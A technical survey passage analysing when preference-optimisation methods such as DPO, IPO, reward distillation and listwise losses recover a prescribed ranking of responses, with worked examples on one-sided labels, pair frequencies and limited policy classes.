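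When $n$ raters each rank the same $m$ responses, the optimum of ordinary IPO is the proportional Borda policy with $\kappa = 1/(\tau m n)$. In the X, Y and Z election, adding the new rater reduces IPO's log-ratio gap between X and Y from $0.450/\tau$ to $0.444/\tau$, because X's average lead in wins shrinks. IPO with a fixed $\tau$ therefore fails positive involvement in this election, as DPO does. Borda-IPO keeps $\kappa$ fixed and uses total wins, so the gap grows from $27\kappa$ to $28\kappa$. But its policy also becomes more extreme as more people vote, because doubling the number of raters, with the same proportions of votes, doubles every gap.

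Borda-IPO doesn't recover the majority order either. With responses 1, 2 and 3, it still puts response 2 first. It corrects how the policy responds to additional votes but still targets Borda scores.

### A failure or a different target

If the prescribed ranking is the majority order, these results are failures of DPO and IPO that more data will not fix. But Borda scores are also a reasonable target. IPO optimizes for responses that do well on average against the comparison pool, as response 2 does. A majority prefers response 1 to response 2, but only by 51 to 49, while response 2 beats the flawed draft far more often than response 1 does. An ordinary dataset could not establish which response the majority prefers, because telling 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 votes on the same pair.

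The majority order may not exist, and when it does, it treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike. NLHF follows majorities more closely and puts a Condorcet winner first when its penalty is removed, but it violates monotonicity when the penalty is weak. Holliday and colleagues found a CoVal case in which moving a response up in one rater's ranking reduced its NLHF probability from 0.59 to 0.45.

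Shirali and colleagues propose a different standard, the average reward across user types. They show that, under weak assumptions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards order responses the same way for every set of reward functions compatible with the data. The plain average is the natural choice among these sums because it treats people equally. Ordinary datasets don't record who made each comparison, and without that information neither DPO nor any other method can recover this average.

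Their examples show that the three standards can disagree in different ways. In one example, one type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and an equally common type assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward (5, against 4.5 and 4) and is also the majority's choice, by a tiny margin. With uniform sampling, DPO ranks the first response highest. It agrees with the other two standards only if the third response makes up less than about 4% of the samples.

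The other example concerns summaries. One type of user strongly prefers long ones, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium first, although it has the lowest average reward, and the paper calls this "mediocrity promotion". But in the paper's numbers, medium is also the Condorcet winner, with 50.3% of the vote against either alternative, so any objection to ranking it first applies to majority rule as well as to DPO.

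The weakest point in the defence of DPO and IPO is that developers rarely choose the comparison pool to represent anything, and often use whatever responses the available models produced. Including a response that nobody would want can then change which of two good ones ranks higher. In a Pew survey question about electric cars, Shirali and colleagues found that a moderate change in the pool changed which option had the highest Borda score. Even with perfect optimisation, a Borda ranking is much harder to defend as a definition of "better" when the pool is accidental than when it is carefully chosen.

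## Training labels that always point one way

The DPO and IPO optima described so far assume that the labels on each pair occur in their true proportions. Most datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) models the number of raters who choose a given response as a binomial draw. The table applies this model to a pair for which 80% of people prefer the better response.

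| Raters per pair | All choose the better response | All choose the worse response | Raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | never |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | almost never | 89% |

With only one rater, the worse response looks like the unanimous choice one time in five. Even with three raters, all three labels agree for about half of such pairs.

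### Why DPO has no finite optimum

When the labels appear in their true proportions, the DPO loss on this pair reaches its minimum at $\beta h = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap between the better response and the worse one. If the only label favours the better response, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. They point out that a few labels can easily all agree by chance when the true preference is only 80%. The log-odds scale is also a problem when preferences are not unanimous, because raising a preference from 50% to 80% adds the same 1.39 to the reward difference as raising it from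 99% to 99.75%.

The penalty stops constraining the policy because $\beta$ enters the DPO loss only as a multiplier of $h$. Doubling $\beta$ halves the gap at which the loss reaches a given value, but no value of $\beta$ gives the loss a minimum. The gap does grow more slowly as training continues, and in practice training stops while it is still finite. For an isolated pair and a tabular policy, each further unit of $\beta h$ takes roughly 2.7 times as many gradient steps as the one before.

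If the label is right, the growing gap eventually corrects any error in the reference model. But for the one pair in five whose label names the worse response, the gap eventually produces the wrong order. A tabular policy does not average these errors across pairs.

Azar and colleagues argue that one-sided labels affect standard RLHF less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels and gives finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. They prove in an appendix that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, provided that the reward model's loss has a minimiser. With one-sided labels, it often has none.

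The DPO loss can have a finite minimum even when the labels for each pair all point one way. For example, if the only labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, the loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal. For a tabular policy, the loss has no minimum exactly when the responses to some prompt can be split into two groups such that at least one label compares the groups and all such labels favour the same group. Widening the gap in implicit reward between the groups then always lowers the loss. The simplest case is a prompt with a single labelled pair.

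### Probability on responses outside the data

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) describe every policy that minimises the DPO loss in a simple setting where no response appears in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response.

They first prove that the log-ratio gap of every labelled pair is infinite at any global optimum, for any $\beta > 0$. Because the pairs share no responses, each pair's loss can go to zero independently. The winner's probability cannot exceed one, so an infinite gap requires the loser's probability to be zero. A policy is therefore globally optimal if and only if every losing response has a probability of zero and every winning response has a positive probability, however small. (A softmax policy can only approach such an optimum, since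 it never gives a response exactly zero.)

This leaves the winners' probabilities almost unconstrained. Suppose a reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only label is A over B. One policy gives A a probability of 0.999, and another gives A a probability of 0.000001 and C nearly all the rest. If A is $e^{50}$ times as probable as B under both policies, both have a DPO loss of 0.0067 at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss doesn't depend on C, so the set of optima includes policies that give nearly all their probability to responses that no rater saw.

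The theorem does not determine which optimum training approaches, but we can work it out for a tabular policy. Each gradient step raises the winner's parameter, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Training that starts from the reference model ends up giving the winners nearly all the probability and C almost none. The degenerate optima are more of a danger in a real network, where responses share weights and winners can lose probability while the loss falls. Fisch and colleagues show this for a model that ignores word order.

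A tabular policy can still misrank unlabelled pairs. Suppose the prescribed order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the only labels are 1 over 2 and 3 over 4. The first gradient step from a uniform reference model then raises responses 1 and 3 and lowers 2 and 4, which puts response 3 above response 2 even though that pair has no label. IPO also produces this error.

### What a finite target costs IPO

IPO's fixed target gap, $m = 1/(2\tau)$, rules out infinite gaps. Fisch and colleagues test what happens to the gaps when a dataset gains a label that its other labels already imply.

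Suppose the labels are 3 over 2 and 2 over 1, and the reference model is uniform. IPO can meet both targets exactly, so the total gap between 3 and 1 is $2m$. Now add the label 3 over 1, which agrees with the other two. Its target is also $m$, and the three targets conflict. With $g$ for each of the two smaller gaps, which are equal by symmetry, the loss is

$$2(g-m)^2 + (2g-m)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $g = 2m/3$. The total gap shrinks from $2m$ to $4m/3$. For a chain of $n$ responses, adding all the implied labels reduces the total from $(n-1)m$ to $2(n-1)m/n$. With ten responses, that is a drop from $9m$ to $1.8m$.

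Fisch and colleagues object that the added label should increase confidence that 3 is better than 1, not bring their scores closer together. But if raters compare all the responses equally often, IPO's objective prescribes exactly this smaller gap, which is the difference in Borda scores divided by $\tau$. The wider gap came from a dataset that left a comparison out, which violates the assumption of independent draws in the derivation of the IPO loss. Both gaps give the right order. The conflict between targets affects the ranking when raters compare some pairs much more often than others.

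### A reversal from labels that all agree

The following derivation uses a tabular policy and a uniform reference model. The labels are 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 1 over 4, all consistent with the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Let the pair of responses 1 and 2 appear $w$ times as often as each of the other three pairs, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the gaps between neighbours in this order. (Here $c$ is just a gap, not the reference log-ratio.) The IPO loss is proportional to

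$$w(a-m)^2 + (b-m)^2 + (c-m)^2 + (a+b+c-m)^2.$$

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

$$a = m\,\frac{3w-1}{3w+1}, \qquad b = c = m\,\frac{w+1}{3w+1}.$$

If $w$ is below one third, $a$ is negative and response 2 ranks above response 1. The targets for the labels 2 over 3 and 3 over 4 together place response 2 $2m$ above response 4, while the target for 1 over 4 places response 1 only $m$ above response 4. A policy that meets these three targets ranks 2 above 1, and the rare label 1 over 2 has too little weight to reverse that order.

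| Relative frequency $w$ | Gap 1 to 2 | Gaps 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 | Gap 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50m$ | $0.50m$ | $1.50m$ |
| 1/3 | $0$ | $0.67m$ | $1.33m$ |
| 0.2 | $-0.25m$ | $0.75m$ | $1.25m$ |
| 0.1 | $-0.54m$ | $0.85m$ | $1.15m$ |

With $\tau = 0.1$ and $w = 0.1$, the probabilities of responses 1 to 4 are about 0.063, 0.924, 0.013 and 0.0002. Response 2 is about 15 times as probable as response 1, even though response 1 never lost a comparison and beat response 2 every time. Changing $\tau$ rescales the gaps between responses but can't change their order.

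One might object that raters seldom label the same pair several times. But the reversal does not need repeated labels. Replace responses 3 and 4 with four separate copies of them, so that response 2 beats each copy of 3, each copy of 3 beats its own copy of 4, and response 1 beats each copy of 4. With the label 1 over 2, that makes thirteen labels on ten responses, one per compared pair. Each set of copies favours a gap of $-m$ between responses 1 and 2 with a third of the weight of a direct label, because the discrepancy is spread over three comparisons. The best gap is therefore

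$$m\,\frac{1-4/3}{1+4/3} = -\frac{m}{7},$$

and response 2 again ranks first. Preferences that fit no single order are not to blame, since all the labels agree. If the same raters compared every pair equally often, IPO would recover the order.

DPO has a different problem with the original four labels. Every pair's loss approaches zero if all the gaps grow together, so in the limit all four compared pairs are in the right order but their gaps are unbounded. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a more general version for networks that stay close enough to their starting point for a linear approximation to be accurate. The direction of the total update converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, as in logistic regression on separable data. This direction spaces the four responses evenly, regardless of $w$.

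During training, however, DPO can put response 2 above response 1. In a numerical solution with small gradient steps and $w = 0.1$, response 1 leads at first. Response 2 overtakes it when the total loss has fallen by about 40%, and response 1 regains the lead only when the loss has fallen by about 90%. In between, $\beta a$ drops to about −0.25. At $\beta = 0.1$, response 2 is then about 12 times as probable as response 1, which is close to IPO's final error. A total loss below $w\log 2$ rules out the reversal, because the pair alone contributes at least that much when responses 1 and 2 are in the wrong order.

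### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose to replace the binary labels with the scores of an explicit reward model. The policy learns to match the reward differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,h_\theta(y,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

They prove that for any finite reward function, the minimiser of this loss is the RLHF optimum for the same reward and $\beta$. The RLHF optimum makes every squared term zero, so any minimiser must have the same probability ratios between responses. The theorem holds even if preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, but the training pairs must cover every response the model could write.

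Distillation removes both the four-response reversal and the infinite gaps. Its targets are reward differences, which add up along a chain of responses, so a tabular policy can meet every target at once and the frequency of each pair no longer matters. IPO instead sets the same target gap for every label. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, a policy that meets the first two targets has a gap between A and C that is twice the third target, so it cannot meet all three.

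The repair has limits. The coverage condition is far from met when developers reuse the pairs in the preference data, as Fisch and colleagues suggest, so the loss still does not determine the probability of unseen responses. Because the reward gaps are finite, a large enough reference log-ratio can again keep a pair in the wrong order. The reward model also learns from the same one-sided labels. Its rewards are finite because its training is regularised or stops early, so distillation relies on the underfitting that Azar and colleagues credit for RLHF's robustness. If the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the policy learns the same wrong ranking.

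### Pessimism about the reward

A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible ones. Their pessimistic objective chooses the policy whose improvement over the reference model, minus the usual KL penalty, is largest under the least favourable reward model in the set. They prove that, of the RLHF optima for the reward models in the set, the solution is the one closest to the reference model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

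The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the set also contains all mixtures of its reward models but can fail for a finite list. It fails, for example, when there are two equally probable responses and two reward models that prefer different ones by the same margin. Any move away from the reference model then scores worse under one of the reward models, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference model. This policy is the RLHF optimum for the average of the two reward models, but not for either one alone.

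The practical versions add $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the loss. Added to the ordinary DPO loss, this gives pessimistic DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The KL divergence is taken in the direction that becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model might produce, so neither winners nor losers can fall to zero probability. Fisch and colleagues approximate the penalty on the labelled responses and find an optimal gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\alpha-1)$ for an isolated pair, where $\alpha > 1$ grows as the penalty weakens.

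Like IPO, pessimistic DPO therefore has a constant target for each isolated pair. But its loss does not rise quadratically beyond the target, so an implied label causes less conflict. In a test with three responses, adding a label that prefers response 3 to response 1 visibly compressed IPO's probabilities but had no perceptible effect on pessimistic DPO's.

That test used equally frequent labels. In the four-response example with $w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, minimising the pessimistic loss (averaged over labels) wrongly puts response 2 above response 1 when $\gamma$ is between roughly 0.1 and 2.5. The order is right with a weaker penalty, because DPO's larger gaps dominate, and with a stronger one, although the gaps are then tiny. Fisch and colleagues used $\gamma$ values of at most 0.01 in their experiments, so the reversal may be rare at practical settings.

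### Evidence for the repairs

In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human labels for pairs of Reddit summaries. They used it to relabel every pair, so each pair's label always pointed one way. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, and measured how much each policy improved on the starting model in oracle reward.

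When longer summaries were preferred at most half the time, all the distilled policies beat DPO and IPO, and the best one generally used an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO without distillation did no better than the distilled methods, which suggests that bounding the gaps was not enough to produce the improvement.

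The ensemble's success probably has more to do with length. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy tended to match the reward models trained on data that favoured long ones, and the oracle was also biased toward length. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, without an artificial bias, the ensemble method did only slightly better than DPO, winning 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model against DPO's 64.2%. None of these results measures the order of a fixed set of responses.

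Some datasets already contain ratings, which can play a similar role. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents three ways to supplement the binary label with the rating gap between the winner and loser.

- RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from $\beta h$ inside the logistic loss. The required gap is larger when the ratings differ more, but the loss still has no finite minimum on a one-sided pair.
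- RIPO makes the same change to a squared loss. Its target for $\beta h$ is one half plus the scaled rating gap. The constant half can still cause a reversal if the ratings of two responses are close.
- ML-RDPO adds the distillation loss, weighted by confidence in the ratings, to the DPO loss. For an isolated one-sided pair, the optimal $\beta h$ lies between the rating gap and the rating gap plus the assumed variance of the ratings.

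In theory, the ratings reduce the amount of data needed. The known error bound for DPO contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because near-unanimous labels carry little information about the size of a reward difference. Viano and colleagues prove bounds without this factor when the ratings are accurate, and show that moderate errors in the ratings do not eliminate the benefit. Averaged over three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, followed by ML-RDPO. RDPO, unlike ML-RDPO, leaves the gaps unbounded, so these win rates are not evidence that bounding the gaps matters most for generation quality.

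### Learning from a whole ranked list

If raters rank several responses to a prompt, the dataset has a comparison for every pair of them. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to these rankings. It builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If responses A, B and C have rewards of $\log 4$, $\log 2$ and 0, the ranking A, B, C has probability $\frac{4}{7}\times\frac{2}{3} \approx 0.38$.

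Rafailov and colleagues give a version of DPO for this model, in which the implicit reward takes the place of the reward. For a list with the best response first,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}}\right],$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the implicit reward of the response in position $k$. With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

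Training on a complete list prevents the four-response reversal, even partway through training. If a tabular policy with a uniform reference model gives two neighbours in the list the same probability, the gradients for their parameters differ only because of the choice between them, and the next small step raises the better one above the worse one. Neighbours that start with equal probability therefore never end up in the wrong order. This result depends little on the Plackett–Luce formula, since the same argument works for ordinary DPO on all pairs from the list with equal weights, and IPO on all pairs spaces the responses evenly in the right order.

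Training on a ranked list does not bound the gaps between responses. With one ranking per prompt, the labels always favour the same order, as they do with one label per pair, and the loss approaches zero only as the gaps between neighbouring responses grow to infinity. The loss also depends only on the ratios between the listed responses' probabilities, so these can all fall by the same factor, with unlisted responses gaining probability, without changing the loss.

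Using a ranked list doesn't remove the dependence on the reference model either. If many raters supply lists and their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the population optimum is again the RLHF optimum. For D, E and F at $\beta = 1$, the probability order is still E, D, F. With a single list, as with one-sided pairs, the gaps outgrow the reference model's errors, but only if training continues long enough.

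### Other listwise losses

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) connects preference training to learning to rank, a field that developed methods for ordering search results. It applies seven ranking losses to the same scores, the implicit rewards. Each response has a label $\psi$ between 0 and 1, which is a reward model's estimate of its average chance of beating the responses in its list. This label is a Borda score, so the target order is the Borda order.

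The next table gives the optimal scores for one list when a tabular policy can set them freely, which follow directly from the losses. The win rates are for summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained on lists of eight. A PaLM 2 model compared each summary with a reference summary.

| Loss | Optimal scores $s$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $s_i = \psi_i$ | 39.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | $\sigma(s_i) = \psi_i$ | 49.3% |
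| Softmax cross-entropy | $s_i - s_j = \log(\psi_i/\psi_j)$ | 58.6% |
| Pairwise hinge | better response ahead by at least 1 | 67.2% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | unbounded gaps | 67.1% |
| Plackett–Luce | unbounded gaps | 67.1% |
| Lambda loss | unbounded gaps | 68.3% |

The losses with exact finite targets did worst. All runs used $\beta = 0.05$, and a different value might have suited these losses better, so the result does not show that finite targets are harmful. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the first two losses to their lack of direct comparisons, and consider softmax cross-entropy better suited to lists with only a few relevant items.

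The lambda loss, which they recommend, is DPO's logistic loss on every pair, weighted by

$$\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_j)}\right|,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the position of response $i$ when the current scores determine the order. Pairs count more if their labels differ greatly or if one of them is near the top. For a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the first factor for the top and bottom responses is about 50 times as large as for labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO treats these lists identically.

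The weights change how quickly pairs separate but not the limit, since each weighted logistic term still falls toward zero as its gap grows. The lambda loss also leaves the reference model in the scores. The lambda loss's lead in the table is within the margin of error, but human raters preferred its summaries more clearly, choosing them as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO on all pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. It also led DPO by 27.1% to 25.5% in a smaller test with human rankings of three responses, but with only 155 prompts the difference is two or three responses.

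Direct measurements of order suggest that replacing pairs with a Plackett–Luce list helps only a little. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen models on lists of five responses, using the same number of steps for each loss. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the Spearman correlation with the target order was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after pairwise DPO and 0.11 after the Plackett–Luce version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.448 after pairwise DPO and 0.453 after the Plackett–Luce version.

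The paper's own ranked-list loss, based on the reverse KL divergence, reached 0.16 and 0.48. Unlike DPO, it fixes the level of each implicit reward as well as the differences between them. For a single list of five responses, each rank has one weight as a preferred response and another as a worse alternative, and the optimal implicit reward is the logarithm of the first weight divided by the second. With the weights used in the experiments, this is about 2.0 for the second response, 0.4 for the third and −1.1 for the fourth. The listed responses therefore can't all lose probability without raising the loss.

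The top and bottom responses still have no finite optimum, because the top response is never rejected and the bottom one is never preferred. The gaps between the middle responses are finite, which limits how large a reference error the loss can correct. Between the second and third responses, the log-ratio gap is $1.6/\beta$, or about 16 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference log-ratio favoring the third response is larger than this, the two stay in the wrong order, as with IPO.

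### Lists with unknown comparisons

A complete ranking can put responses in order where the evidence does not. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, consider programs that pass different tests. If one program passes tests 1 and 2, another only test 1 and a third only test 3, the first is clearly better than the second, but neither is clearly better or worse than the third. Their method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all complete rankings that fit the known comparisons. In this example, three rankings fit, and the third program's score cancels out of the total.

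POLPO is the same as DPO when there is only one comparison, and it treats several comparisons as one joint observation. The four labels 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 1 over 4 are consistent only with the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, so POLPO has the same loss as Plackett–Luce on the full list, and how rarely one comparison appears no longer matters. The comparisons must not contain a cycle, which is guaranteed when they come from test results but not when they come from different raters.

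In a small program-writing task, POLPO reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all five runs for each of three targets, after sampling about 100,000 programs. Training on the share of tests passed reached that level in only one to three of the five runs, even with 512,000 programs. Yamashita and colleagues kept DPO's score, the scaled log-ratio to a fixed reference model, so a program that passes more tests than another can have a higher score and still be less probable.

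## Policies too limited to express the target ranking

Nearly all the exact results so far are for tabular policies. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, and there are far more responses than weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, but a large model may have only 8 billion weights.

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the log-probability of a response $y$ changes by about $\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \Delta\theta$. With $d$ weights and $m$ responses, the possible changes span at most $d$ dimensions of the $m$ that a tabular policy could use. Implicit rewards are $\beta$ times these changes, so they also span at most $d$ dimensions.

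### DPO as a weighted projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* works out what DPO does when the true rewards fall outside the set that the policy can express. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times raters compare responses $i$ and $j$, and let $p_\theta(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta h_\theta(i,j))$ be the preference probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. With exact preference probabilities, minimising the DPO loss is the same as solving

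$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(i \succ j)\,\|\,p_\theta(i \succ j)\big),$$

where each term is the divergence between two coin flips. The proof is short. The expected loss on a pair is the entropy of the true preference, which training can't change, plus this divergence.

DPO therefore projects the true rewards onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the true rewards are in that set, every term can be zero at once and the counts $n_{ij}$ are irrelevant, as they are for a tabular policy when preferences fit Bradley–Terry. If they are outside it, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits more closely. Unlimited data with no labelling errors doesn't remove this trade-off, because the formula already assumes such data.

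The projection also need not find the expressible reward closest to the true one by any ordinary measure of distance. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) says that its own methods, with a limited policy class, find the solution that best fits the preferences. Bounding that solution's distance from the true reward would require a further assumption, roughly that the objective gets worse in proportion to the distance.

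### An example with three responses

The misspecification paper's main example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the prescribed ranking puts response 2 first, response 1 second and response 3 last. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference model has $t=0$, so it is uniform.

The log-ratio gap is $2t$ between responses 1 and 2, $t$ between 1 and 3, and $-t$ between 2 and 3. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

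$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\beta t)-\sigma(-1)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(\beta t)-\sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(\beta t)-\sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

Fitting each pair alone would give a different value of $\beta t$: −0.5 for responses 1 and 2, −2 for 2 and 3, and +1 for 1 and 3. Fitting all three pairs together gives a compromise that depends on the counts. In the table, setting $\beta = \tau = 1$ reproduces the paper's values of $t$ for DPO and IPO. The values for DPOP and AuxDPO come from the paper's experiments. DPOP is a variant of DPO with a penalty that keeps the preferred responses likely, and AuxDPO is the paper's proposed fix.

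| Counts $n_{12}, n_{23}, n_{13}$ | Method | $t$ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | tie |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPOP | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 2, 3, 1 |
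| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.04 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 2, 3, 1 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best response the least probable, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. The causes in the earlier sections cannot explain this result, because the reference model is uniform, the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly and the optimisation is exact.

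DPO gives a positive $t$ whenever $n_{13}$ exceeds $2n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}$, and IPO has the same threshold. With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, 19 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are enough to make $t$ positive. The paper states its result for large $\beta$, where its general approximations are accurate, but in this example $\beta$ only rescales $t$ and can't change the order.

### What the policy could have learned

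Response 3 is always between the other two, because 1 is between $e^t$ and $e^{-t}$. The policy can therefore express only two strict orders, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1). The prescribed ranking (2, 1, 3) is not one of them, so even the balanced runs recover only the top response.

The same is true of AuxDPO. The paper states that AuxDPO "is able to maintain the correct ordering", but the probabilities it reports are about 0.3 for response 3 and 0.19 for response 1, although response 1 has the higher reward. No training method could recover the full order with this policy. AuxDPO still puts the best response first and raises the average reward, which is a real improvement over DPO with the unbalanced counts.

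Whether DPO's choice counts as a failure depends on the measure. A positive $t$ orders only the pair 1 and 3 correctly, and a negative $t$ orders only the other two. If majority verdicts supply the labels, DPO's policy agrees with 50 of the 60 unbalanced comparisons, a ranking accuracy of 83%, and AuxDPO's agrees with 10, or 17%. DPO gave up the best response to fit the pair that made up most of the data. (It doesn't simply count pairs, though. With 15 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 instead of 50, DPO would choose a negative $t$, which orders fewer comparisons correctly than a positive one.)

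In fact, a one-parameter policy of this form never misses an order that it can express. Suppose the probability of response $i$ is proportional to $e^{t\phi_i}$, where $\phi_i$ is a fixed number, the reference model is uniform, and the target is the order of the $\phi_i$. The slope of the DPO loss at $t=0$ is

$$-\beta\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\big(p^*(i\succ j)-\tfrac12\big)\,(\phi_i-\phi_j).$$

If majorities agree with the target order, the last two factors have the same sign for every pair, so the slope is negative. The loss is convex in $t$, so its minimum is at a positive $t$ (or at infinity, if the labels are one-sided), and the policy has the right order. The pair counts, $\beta$ and the exact preference probabilities don't affect this order. If the target is the reverse order, the same argument gives a negative $t$. The argument also applies to IPO. If the rewards in the example were 0,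 2 and 1, DPO would recover the order 2, 3, 1 however unbalanced the counts were.

The three-response example therefore shows that DPO can choose the worse of two wrong orders. We would need to examine policies with more parameters to learn whether DPO can also miss a correct order that the policy can express.

### Missing an order that the policy can express

DPO can miss a target order that the policy can express, even when the policy has only two parameters. A hypothetical policy distinguishes answers only by whether they contain an example and whether they cite a source. Each feature has a weight, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its features' weights. The reference model is uniform and $\beta=1$. The policy can express the target order in the table below, because any positive weights produce it as long as the example has the larger weight.

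Suppose raters only compare answers with both features to answers with only a source, and answers with only a source to answers with neither. DPO then fits both reward differences exactly, with a weight of $3.5-2=1.5$ for the example and 2 for the source.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example and source | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| Example only | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
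| Source only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The two middle answers are in the wrong order. An example is worth less when the answer already has a source, and the data measure the example's value only in that case. DPO recovers the full order when every pair is compared equally often, but unequal counts can leave two answers reversed. With 50 comparisons of each of the original two pairs and 5 of each of the other four, the weights are about 1.67 and 1.77, and the order is still wrong.

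Equal counts are not a general solution either. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features and trained on complete rankings from every rater. Its results carry over to DPO when the reference model is uniform and the policy is log-linear, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle}$ for a feature vector $\phi(y)$. The log-ratio gap is then $\langle\theta,\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle$, so the DPO loss is the usual loss for a linear reward model with weights $\beta\theta$.

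They test two requirements. *Pareto optimality* means that if every rater prefers one response to another, the learned reward should rank it higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if a majority order exists and some choice of weights can produce it, training should produce it. They prove that minimising the loss can violate both. The result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the error grows, provided in either case that a tie does not give the lowest possible loss. This covers the DPO and IPO losses and the hinge loss of SLiC-HF.

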